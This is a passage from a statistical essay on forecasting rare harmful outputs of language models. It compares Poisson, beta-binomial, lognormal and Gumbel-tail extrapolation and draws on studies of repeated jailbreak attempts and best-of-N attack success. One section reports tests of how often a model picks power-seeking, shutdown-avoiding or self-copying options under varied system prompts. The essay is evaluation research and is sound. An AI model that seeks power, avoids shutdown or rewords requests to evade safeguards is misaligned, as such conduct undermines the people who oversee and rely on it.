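Five or more incidents in one month would happen about once in 180 years under the Poisson fit and once in 36 years under the negative binomial. With less than eleven years of data, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the true rate.

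Counting media reports instead of incidents changes the results. The 75 incidents led to 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each. If incidents followed a Poisson distribution and all the reports of an incident appeared in the same month, the monthly number of reports would have a dispersion index of at least 7.5, and higher if coverage varied between incidents. Abraham and colleagues call the overdispersion by incident date modest compared with their analysis by report date. Elsewhere they put the variance in their case studies at 12 to 14 times the mean, which presumably refers to reports. The trend also reverses, with the series by report date declining.

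News coverage of AI incidents can be very uneven. *RiskNet* (2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 reports each, and fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident. If that exponent describes how common each number is, as is usual, the fitted distribution has an infinite variance. Fitting a distribution to the mean and variance of report counts could then be as unstable as it is for superspreading, and the result would describe news coverage rather than harm.

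Studies also differ in how they date and define an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, uses the date the harm began if it is recorded, and otherwise the date in the database. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. The database also has a category for *variants*, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as events with similar causes and harms to an earlier incident. If an analyst counts each cluster as one incident, much of the overdispersion disappears. An index near 1 is then evidence that clusters occur independently, but not that individual harms do.

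Media-based counts can miss many incidents that mandatory reports capture. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, and Abraham and colleagues found as many as 22 in a month. The correlation between the monthly counts of these collisions and of incidents in the database was only 0.12.

Their second case study covers 296 deepfake incidents over 103 months. A Poisson model that allowed for the availability of deepfake software left residual variation 1.85 times what it predicted, so they used a negative binomial. They set 1/r to 1.5, although 0.5 fitted the data better, because 0.5 left too little variation for the next step, a search for sudden changes in risk. The higher value may be sensible for that search, but it would be a poor choice for estimating a tail. At 6.5 incidents a month, the average since March 2022, the chance of 30 or more in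 a month is 2.6% when 1/r is 1.5 and 0.26% when it is 0.5.

### Matching the distribution to the cause

The choice of distribution depends on why harms cluster, which an evaluator can learn from incident investigations and system logs as well as counts. If many conditions change gradually from day to day, such as the mix of users and requests, a negative binomial is a reasonable first choice. If a fault is either present or absent, a Poisson distribution with one rate for each state may be enough. If harms come in separate bursts, a compound Poisson works better, and the evaluator can estimate the cluster sizes directly by tracing harms to their sources. If harms set off other harms, a generalized Poisson is more suitable. All of these distributions treat every harm in a cluster as equally serious.

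The next step is to compare the observed share of periods without harm with the share expected under the fitted distribution. This check is useful because it relies on common events. Suppose the company's counts follow the Neyman type A distribution, but an evaluator has fitted a negative binomial. Over 100 days, the evaluator would expect about 45 days without harm and see about 61, a difference of more than three standard errors. A check based on days with 20 or more harms would take years. Comparing the shares of harm-free days is less effective when the distributions are similar. Separating the negative binomial from the generalized Poisson by two standard errors would take nearly 700 days.

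A distribution can match the share of harm-free days and still give the wrong probability of a rare harm. Clusters of exactly five and a rate that is either 0 or 6 give almost the same share of harm-free days, 67.0% and 66.7%, but their chances of 20 or more harms differ by a factor of about 450. Here the counts on the other days distinguish the two, because clusters of exactly five can produce only multiples of five.

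Often several distributions will remain plausible, and the evaluator should report the tail probability under each. Choosing the lowest requires a specific reason. For the distribution in which the rate is either 0 or 6, that reason would have to be something in the system that stops the rate from going above 6, such as a limit on how much traffic any one release can handle. The fact that the rate has not yet gone above 6 is much weaker support.

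## Fitting a beta distribution to predict repeated attempts

When somebody tries one prompt many times, an evaluator needs a distribution for the harm rate p, which lies between 0 and 1. In the running example (μ = 0.001, σ = 0.01), the mean and variance alone allow the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 attempts to be anywhere from 0.99% to 59%. To get a single figure, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the distribution, usually the beta. Researchers have tested the beta distribution on language models whose harm rates they knew from thousands of runs per prompt, and it predicted well. But they fitted it to the full counts of harms rather than to a mean and variance, and the harms in those tests were much more common than one in a thousand.

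### The moment fit

A beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and gives a harm rate p a density proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

α controls the shape near 0 and β the shape near 1. If both are 1, all rates are equally likely. If α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches 0, so many prompts are almost perfectly safe.

The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β) and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). Setting these equal to the given μ and σ² produces the two-moment fit:

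α + β = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

α = μ(α + β)

In the running example, α + β = 0.000999/0.0001 − 1 = 8.99, so α is 0.00899 and β is 8.98.

The beta distribution is easy to update. After each run, the distribution for that prompt's rate is still a beta, with α increased by 1 if the run was harmful and β increased by 1 if it was harmless. A prompt whose only run so far was harmful therefore has an expected rate of (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) = 1.00899/9.99 = 0.101, which is the harm-weighted rate b. A prompt that has been harmless in all j of its runs has an expected rate of α/(α + β + j).

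The chance that k attempts are all harmless is the product of the chances that each one is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write this product using the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

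k-attempt harm probability = 1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)).

Software should work with the logarithms of these gamma functions, because the functions themselves soon become too large for a computer to store.

For the running example, the formula gives 0.70% for ten attempts, 2.3% for 100 and 4.2% for 1,000. If all prompts were identical, the figure for 1,000 attempts would be 63.2%.

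### Why the chance of no harm follows a power law

Each further attempt adds less risk than the one before, because a prompt that keeps producing harmless answers is increasingly likely to be a safe one. After j harmless runs, the chance that the next is harmful is α/(α + β + j), or about α/j when j is large. These chances add up to about α ln k over k attempts, so the chance of no harm falls roughly as e^(−α ln k), which is k^(−α). With the right constant, the formula for large k is

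chance of no harm ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α).

In the running example, the constant is 1.019, and the approximation agrees to within 0.01 percentage points with the exact formula at 1,000 attempts. At ten attempts, it gives a 0.15% chance of harm, but the exact figure is 0.70%. Feng and colleagues correct for small k by replacing k with k + β + (α − 1)/2, which raises the estimate to 0.70%.

Because the power law's exponent is so small, making ten times as many attempts reduces the chance of no harm by only 2%. Even a million attempts at a randomly drawn prompt would therefore have just a 10% chance of causing harm.

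The exponent can matter more than the harm rate on a single attempt. Feng and colleagues compared automated attacks, which reword harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a higher success rate on the first attempt but a fitted α of only 0.16. Another had an α of 0.37 and was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. (In a later passage, Feng and colleagues write that risk grows faster when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.)

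*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why power laws appear in data from repeated attempts. Earlier experiments had found them both when models attempted mathematics problems and when models were prompted for harmful answers. This was puzzling because, for any one prompt with chance p of harm per attempt, the chance of no harm in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual prompts follow this exponential, even when the average over prompts follows a power law.

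This happens because prompts cause their first harm after different numbers of attempts. After k attempts, a prompt with a rate well above 1/k has almost certainly caused a harm, and one with a rate well below 1/k almost certainly hasn't. The chance of no harm is therefore close to the share of prompts with rates below about 1/k. For example, in the fitted beta distribution, 96.3% of prompts have rates below 0.001, and the chance of no harm in 1,000 attempts is 95.8%.

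Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b (here b is not the harm-weighted rate), if the density of harm rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. The beta distribution has such a density, with b = α, but so do many other distributions.

The power law therefore depends on the set of prompts. In the earlier experiments, attacks on one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, succeeded much faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every prompt eventually produced a harmful answer from this model within the number of attempts made, so there were no very safe prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. They also conjecture that power laws are common in published results partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty,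 and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. If so, there is less reason to expect a power law in ordinary use of a model.

### What the mean and variance leave out

For many attempts, the prediction depends on how many prompts have rates near zero. The mean and variance give little information about those prompts, because both depend mostly on the prompts with high rates. In the fitted distribution, only 1.8% of prompts have rates above 0.01, but they cause 92% of the harms and account for more than 99% of the average squared rate.

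The moment fit nevertheless implies that 90% of the other prompts have rates below one in a million, and that 55% have rates below 10⁻³⁰. No evaluation could check the second figure. Both figures follow from assuming that a curve chosen to match the riskiest prompts also describes the safest ones.

Some prompts may never cause harm, perhaps because a filter blocks them every time. A beta distribution doesn't allow this. It gives every prompt a rate above zero, so the predicted k-attempt harm probability approaches 1 as the attempts continue. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts has a rate of exactly zero and the rest follow a beta distribution. The probability then levels off at 1 − π.

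Second, there may be no perfectly safe prompts at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, analyse populations in which even the safest prompts have a harm rate of some f above zero. For large k, the chance of no harm is then approximately

constant × (1 − f)^k × k^(−ν),

where ν depends on how common prompts with rates close to f are. If f is zero, this is the power law again. Otherwise the factor (1 − f)^k eventually dominates, and the chance of no harm falls exponentially.

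The table applies both changes to the running example. All three populations have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Harm rates | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 2.3% | 4.2% | 10% |
| 90% of prompts never fail, the rest follow a beta | 2.2% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Beta, but no rate is below one in a million | 2.3% | 4.3% | 67% |

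The three probabilities are nearly the same up to 1,000 attempts, but at a million attempts the highest is about ten times the lowest. A minimum rate of one in a million contributes only 0.1% of the mean, which is too little to detect in any realistic estimate of μ or σ. It is also hard to test whether some prompts never fail. If an evaluator ran each prompt 100 times and measured the share of prompts that caused any harm, they would need nearly 80,000 prompts to separate 2.3% from 2.2% by two standard errors.

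Halder and colleagues found evidence of exponential behaviour in real models. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B harmful questions without any attack, its safest prompts had harm rates close to zero. Under a strong attack, even the safest prompts had a harm rate of about 10%, and the chance of no harm fell much faster than a power law. For a stronger OpenAI model, the power law still held under attack. They saw similar trends in other open models with up to 70 billion parameters, though their code could not track the chance of no harm below about one in a thousand.

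For any fixed list of prompts, the chance of no harm can't follow a power law forever, because the list has a lowest harm rate. If that rate is above zero, the chance falls exponentially once the number of attempts is much larger than one divided by the rate. If the rate is zero, the chance levels off.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER. It doesn't use the moment fit. If a prompt causes h harms in n runs, the probability of that result under a beta distribution is

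(number of ways to choose h runs from n) × B(h + α, n − h + β)/B(α, β),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the *beta-binomial* distribution. SABER fits α and β to the counts for all prompts by maximum likelihood.

This approach allows for chance variation between runs, which fitting a beta distribution directly to the observed fractions h/n does not. In the running example, with ten runs per prompt, that variation nearly doubles the variance of the fractions. A moment fit to them would therefore overstate σ² and understate the chance of harm in 1,000 attempts, predicting 2.4% instead of 4.2%.

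For the main test, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They combined three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges that classified answers as harmful or not, for twelve settings in total. In each setting, they ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true share of requests that produce a harm within 1,000 attempts. They then drew 100 of each request's runs, predicted that share from those runs alone, and repeated this five times.

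The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. This is the mean of the twelve published errors and matches the paper's abstract, although its introduction gives 1.25. A simpler baseline, which calculates 1 − (1 − h/n)^1000 for each request, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no harms in 100 runs as one that can never cause harm, and much of SABER's advantage comes from avoiding that mistake.

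SABER's best-performing version doesn't rely on the beta distribution for the whole prediction. It starts from the measured share of requests with no harm in 100 attempts and uses the fit only for the exponent α:

chance of no harm in N attempts = (measured chance of no harm in n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if a quarter of requests cause no harm in 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 25% × 0.1^0.37, or 11%. Starting from the measured 25% corrects some of the error when harm rates don't quite follow a beta distribution.

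Feng and colleagues tested statistically how well a beta distribution fit the rates in each of twelve settings. The fit passed in nine, was marginal in one and failed in two. In the last three, unusually many requests had rates near 0 or near 1. The predictions for the two failed settings were within 2.3 percentage points of the truth, but the marginal setting had the largest error of all, with a prediction of 82.5% against a true value of 88.6%.

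The errors also tend to be in the unsafe direction, with nine of the twelve predictions too low and only two too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias but don't explain it. They also derive confidence intervals for their best version, but these account only for sampling error in α and would be too narrow if the distribution's shape were wrong.

Fewer runs can be enough when the harm is common. In one setting, the prediction for 50 attempts based on ten runs per request was 93.05%, and the true value was 93.3%. Feng and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The estimate of α was most precise with about ten runs on each of 1,000 prompts, as with estimates of σ².

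### Comparing ways to extrapolate

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same maximum likelihood fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They used existing data on coding problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 100 to 200 problems per dataset and 10,000 runs per problem. They tried to predict the share of problems with at least one success in k attempts, for k from 10 to 1,000, where a "success" can be a correct solution or a harmful answer.

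The paper gives several figures for the amount of data behind the predictions. One section gives 1 to 100 runs per problem, and another gives 10 to 1,000 runs in total. The main comparison uses 10,000 runs in total, or 50 to 100 per problem.

Kazdan and colleagues compared their method with two others. The most common method is regression, which plots the share of problems solved against the number of attempts, k, takes logarithms of both and extends a straight line. All the points on the plot come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated, but ordinary regression assumes independent errors. The points also differ in precision. And if the chance of failure is a sum of two power laws, one can dominate at small k and the other at large k. In the tests, regression often predicted success rates above 100%.

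The other competing method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed success fractions into bins and fits a beta distribution to the number of problems in each bin. It did better than regression but consistently predicted too few successes at large k. The beta-binomial fit was the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

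Part of this advantage may come from how Kazdan and colleagues collected the data. Their method always gives the next run to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. This puts more runs on the hardest problems, which determine the outcome at large k. The rival methods used the same number of runs for every problem. Kazdan and colleagues say it was difficult to isolate the benefit of the sampling rule on the real data.

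A simulation separates the two effects. With 64 problems, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only four runs per problem on average, the typical error at 1,000 attempts was:

| Method | Equal runs per problem | More runs on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Binned fit | 17 points | 5 points |

Most of the improvement here comes from the fitting method. But a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the simulation tests the method only when its main assumption is true.

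Other simulations by Kazdan and colleagues drew success rates from different distributions, including the Kumaraswamy, which is similar to the beta. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the Kumaraswamy also produces a power law in the number of attempts. The simulations therefore changed the details of the shape but kept the power law, on which extrapolation depends most.

Kazdan and colleagues also analyse the case where the true rates don't follow a beta distribution. As the number of runs grows for a fixed set of problems, the fit converges to the beta distribution closest to the true rates, in the sense of maximum likelihood. Predictions from that distribution can still be wrong, so more runs won't necessarily remove the error.

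In one example, half of the problems have a success rate of 0.3 and the other half are impossible, so the true success rate for 1,000 attempts is 50%. When each problem got the same number of runs, the predictions were too high and improved slowly, because an impossible problem and a hard one can both fail a few times in a row. Giving more runs to the hard problems brought the predictions close to the truth much faster.

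### When only a mean and variance are available

The same example shows why these results don't validate the moment fit. The success rates have an exact mean of 0.15 and variance of 0.0225, so the moment fit gives α = 0.7 and β = 3.97. The predicted chance of success in 1,000 attempts is 98%, almost twice the true value. Sampling can't explain this error, because the mean and variance are exact. The evaluator would have seen a warning sign in the full counts, since half the problems would have had no successes however many times they were tried.

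The two fits can also disagree when nothing is obviously wrong. In the earlier evaluation, ten runs on each of 1,000 prompts produced ten harms, three of them from one prompt. The moment fit to the pair-counting estimates predicts a 3.9% chance of harm in 1,000 attempts. Maximum likelihood on the same counts gives α = 0.0056 and β = 5.7, and predicts 2.9%.

Neither figure is reliable with so few harms. If the prompt with three harms had caused only two, the moment fit would predict 4.9% and maximum likelihood 3.4%. Removing one harm therefore raises the predicted risk, because it lowers the estimated variance.

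The published tests also cover much higher harm rates than the running example. The α and β that Feng and colleagues report imply mean harm rates between 3% and 68%, and their α ranges from 0.15 to 1.44. In the running example, the mean is 0.1% and α is 0.009. With 159 requests and 100 runs each, only three or four requests would be expected to cause any harm, and the whole fit would depend on them. An average error of 1.66 percentage points is small when the true values are between 72% and 100%, as they were in those tests, but it would be large for a prediction of 4.2%.

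Kazdan and colleagues note that their ground truth of 10,000 runs per problem can't measure rates below about one in 10,000, and that AI companies need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger than they tested. For a million attempts at one prompt, the rates that matter most are around one in a million, and we can't tell from their data or from Feng and colleagues' data whether a beta distribution is accurate at such low rates.

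## Testing normal and lognormal extrapolation on rare model outputs

If an evaluation finds no harms, the counts don't show how harm rates vary. A continuous risk score can help, because even harmless runs differ in their scores. For example, a classifier might rate the danger of each answer from 0 to 100. The evaluator then finds the mean and standard deviation, assumes the scores follow a normal distribution, and calculates the chance of a score high enough to count as harm. If the mean is 40, the standard deviation is 10 and harm starts at 90, the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of reaching it is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

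Fitting a normal or lognormal curve gives a probability for an event that nobody has observed, but the estimate depends on the curve's shape far beyond the data. Two groups of researchers have tested such fits on language models whose true probabilities they knew. In one test, forecasts of the highest harm rate were typically wrong by a factor of more than 200. In the other, the fit was barely more accurate than guessing the same probability for every event.

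### Small errors in the standard deviation

The height of a normal curve z standard deviations from its mean is proportional to e^(−z²/2). If the true standard deviation is larger than the estimate by a small fraction ε, the true tail probability is larger than estimated by a factor of roughly e^(εz²). Because z is squared, an error in the standard deviation that has little effect near the mean can greatly change the probability in the tail.

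| Threshold, in estimated standard deviations above the mean | Normal tail probability | Probability if the true standard deviation is 5% larger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.21% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 |

If the true standard deviation is 5% smaller than the estimated one, the true probability of a score beyond five standard deviations is about a quarter of the estimate. An error of 5% is ordinary, since it is the standard error of a standard deviation estimated from 200 normally distributed scores. With 1,000 scores the standard error is 2.2%, which still changes the probability by a factor of 1.75. Collecting more scores reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error from assuming a normal distribution when the scores don't follow one.

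### Choosing a scale for harm rates

A normal distribution doesn't suit harm rates themselves. In the running example (μ = 0.001, σ = 0.01), it would give 46% of prompts a harm rate below zero. In the concentrated population, one prompt in 101 has a harm rate of 0.101, but the normal distribution would put the chance of a rate at least that high at 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

One alternative is a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm rate is normally distributed, so rates can't be negative. Matching the mean and variance gives the logarithm a variance of ln(1 + σ²/μ²) = 4.6 and a mean of −9.2. The chance of at least one harm in 1,000 attempts at a random prompt is 24%, compared with 4.2% for the beta distribution with the same mean and variance. But the lognormal gives about one prompt in 110,000 a harm rate above 1, which is impossible. Those prompts account for half of the average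 squared harm rate, so the fit matches the variance only by including them.

Jones and colleagues avoid impossible rates by taking logarithms twice. Their score for a query with harm rate p is

score = −ln(−ln p).

A harm rate of 10⁻⁹ has a score of −3.03, a rate of 0.001 has −1.93 and a rate of 0.5 has 0.37. Every score corresponds to a harm rate between 0 and 1. If the scores are normally distributed, −ln p is lognormal, so Jones and colleagues call fitting a normal distribution to the scores the "log-normal method".

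The evaluator needs the mean and standard deviation of the scores, which can't be calculated from μ and σ. To get them, the evaluator has to estimate each query's harm rate. If a query produces no harm in any of its runs, its estimated rate is zero and its score is minus infinity.

### Forecasting from 1,000 queries to 90,000

Jones and colleagues used the log-normal method as a baseline for their own method. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They tested two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each.

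Most experiments measured the probability that a query would produce one particular harmful sentence. This can be calculated from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, so even a tiny rate can be measured without repeated sampling. It understates the full harm rate because it leaves out other sentences with the same information.

Each evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries was used to forecast the highest harm rate among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The log-normal method takes a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the evaluation set. Its forecast is the expected maximum of as many draws from that distribution as there are other queries.

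Their own *Gumbel-tail method* uses only the ten highest scores:

1. For each of the ten scores, estimate the share of queries that score higher.
2. Plot the logarithm of this share against the score and fit a straight line.
3. To forecast for n queries, extend the line until the share is 1/n.
4. Convert the score at that point back into a harm rate.

Suppose 1% of queries have scores above −1.5 and 0.1% have scores above −1.2. These scores correspond to harm rates of 1.1% and 3.6%. Each increase of 0.3 in the score makes queries ten times rarer, so the line reaches one query in 100,000 at a score of −0.6, or a harm rate of 16%.

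A normal curve through the same two points falls faster than the line. On the normal curve, one query in 100,000 has a harm rate above 12%, and rates above 16% are about five times rarer than on the line. The log-normal method can be further off because its curve doesn't have to pass through those points.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type, whose tail probability falls exponentially, partly by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute, so the choice is not a mathematical result about harm rates.

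### How the two methods compared

The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten. An error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Log-normal | Gumbel-tail |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm rate among the queries | 2.37 | 1.67 |
| Share of queries above a given harm rate, from 100 queries | 3.31 | 0.84 |
| Share of queries above a given harm rate, from 1,000 queries | 4.04 | 0.76 |
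| Chance of any harm with one run per query, from 1,000 queries | 2.52 | 1.29 |

For the highest harm rate, the typical error was a factor of about 235 for the log-normal method and 47 for the Gumbel-tail method. The log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time, and the Gumbel-tail forecast 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would give forecasts that are too low half the time, so both methods are biased, but only the log-normal method tends to make a model look safer than it is.

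More data hardly improved the log-normal method. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced its error for the highest harm rate from 2.41 to 2.33, while the Gumbel-tail method's error fell from 2.02 to 1.34. If chance errors in the mean and standard deviation had been the main problem, ten times as many queries should have helped much more, so the shape of the log-normal curve is the more likely cause of the error.

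The gap was widest for the share of queries above a given harm rate. Jones and colleagues measured the harm rate as the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and made a forecast only when none of the evaluation queries exceeded the threshold. The log-normal method was off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 evaluation queries and 11,000 with 1,000. Small errors in the score become large errors in the probability because a normal tail falls so steeply. For example, moving a threshold from 5 to 4.5 standard deviations above the mean makes exceeding it twelve times as likely.

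Jones and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, which cancels much of the chance error. This cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38, but the log-normal error only from 3.66 to 3.45. Most of the log-normal error was therefore common to all the evaluation sets.

The tests estimated the chance of at least one harm across 10,000 to 500,000 queries. The Gumbel-tail method used the observed harm rates for most queries and the fitted line only for the riskiest one in 1,000. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 19, compared with about 330 for the log-normal method.

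Jones and colleagues describe the Gumbel-tail forecasts as high-quality, but the average error doesn't show that some were very far off. They report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest harm rate were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

### Cases where the normal fit did better

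In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a company writes for its product. They measured how often the model chose the worse of two actions in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

For single questions, the log-normal method's error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.12 in powers of ten, a factor of only 1.3, and the Gumbel-tail method's was 0.06. But the log-normal method again did much worse at predicting how common a rare failure would be. Its error for the share of system prompts that would lead to a bad choice was 4.10, compared with 1.05 for the Gumbel-tail method, again in powers of ten.

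The log-normal and Gumbel-tail methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues combined random subsets of ten questions into one score. The log-normal method's average error was 0.06 in the probability itself and 0.14 in powers of ten, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for the Gumbel-tail method. Combining ten questions may have evened out the extremes of individual ones. The log-normal forecasts were still too low 80% of the time.

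In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated harm rates by sampling, as most evaluators have to. They took 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku for substances where harm was not already common. They could not use the log-normal method because too many queries had rates too low to measure with those samples. The Gumbel-tail method needs only the highest rates, and its average error for the highest harm rate was 0.17. Using the highest rate in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47.

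### Limits of the Gumbel-tail method

Using so few scores is a deliberate compromise. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes it as normal practice, since only observations in the tail are relevant for extrapolation. But ten scores can vary a lot between evaluation sets, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the set may be too small to show the extreme tail at all. In forecasts from 100 evaluation queries to 10,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method had a slightly larger error than the log-normal method (2.15 versus 2.10).

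*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the fitted line. First, the logarithm of the tail probability must stay nearly linear in the score up to deployment scale, which is false for normal, lognormal, power-law and bounded tails. Second, the evaluation set must include the kinds of task that will score highest in deployment. In one of the paper's examples, which used natural prompts, the highest deployment scores were above the line, so the forecast was too low.

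Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the type of query changes between evaluation and deployment, or when users adapt to the model's answers. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, and they didn't give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts. Angell and colleagues later used extreme value theory to forecast the worst harm rate among unseen queries. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the other 70%, so their deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as their evaluation set.

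### A normal fit to the margin between words

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tested normal extrapolation on much rarer events. The experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers. These models calculate a number called a *logit* for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and in the experiments they always output the token with the highest logit. The rare event, which stood in for a harmful output, was the model outputting one particular token on a random input.

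The researchers used eight kinds of random input, including English words and fragments of computer code. For each kind, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs (2³²) through each model to find the true probabilities of its output tokens, then generally chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs (2¹⁶). If a token has a probability of 10⁻⁶, that many random runs would fail to produce it 94% of the time.

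The normal fit, called Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit. If this difference has mean M and standard deviation S, a normal distribution gives the chance that it reaches zero. Wu and Hilton actually used a more flexible formula,

exp(−(aM/(S + ε))² + b) + c.

For each kind of input, they chose a, b, c and ε to make the estimates as accurate as possible across the target tokens. To limit overfitting, they scored each token using parameters fitted to the others. This fitting used the true probabilities of similar rare events, which real evaluators would not have. A normal distribution based on M and S alone would probably have done worse.

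The scoring rule was r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero. A score of 2.5 corresponds to an estimate that is five times too low or 32 times too high. The average scores were:

| Model | Same guess for every token | Normal fit | Quadratic Logit Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| Two layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 |
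| Four layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 |

The normal fit improved on a constant guess by only 3% to 5%, and in two of the 24 combinations of model and input it did worse. Chance error in M and S can't explain this. With 65,536 normally distributed values, the standard error of S is about 0.3%, which would change a probability of 10⁻⁹ by only about 10%. Wu and Hilton note that far fewer runs would have been enough to estimate M and S accurately.

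Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the more successful alternative in the table, splits the model's internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the event, was even more accurate.

These events are much simpler than real harms. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the output was a single token. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which points out that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token. Its researchers worry about harms that involve long outputs or actions in the world.

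### Scoring rare-event estimates fairly

Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-examined this benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found problems with the scoring that affect any comparison of such methods. They did not retest the normal fit to the logit difference.

Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which several methods often produce. To avoid infinite penalties, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their own rule gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

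The choice of penalties can reverse the ranking of methods. Parulekar and Liu compared Quadratic Logit Decomposition with their new method, which approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method had an average loss of 17 on the one-layer model, compared with 67 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the new method's loss was 670, compared with 8 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

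The measurements of the true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the events with the fewest occurrences, their method no longer did better on every model under equal penalties, but it kept its advantage when the scoring gave more weight to the rarest events.

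Their method also assumes a distribution for the model's internal state, and they tested how much its shape matters. For 12 target tokens with inputs made of hexadecimal characters, a normal distribution produced estimates at least 1,000 times too low in 92% of cases. With the heaviest-tailed distribution they tried, no estimates were that low. Tail thickness made little difference for the other two kinds of input they tested. A normal distribution may therefore work well on some inputs and fail badly on others, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true probabilities may not be able to tell which.

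### Why a good fit at the centre can fail in the tail

The mean and standard deviation depend mostly on ordinary queries. If scores are normally distributed, the highest 1% contribute only 7% of the variance. Very safe queries therefore affect the forecast for dangerous ones, even if the two are unrelated.

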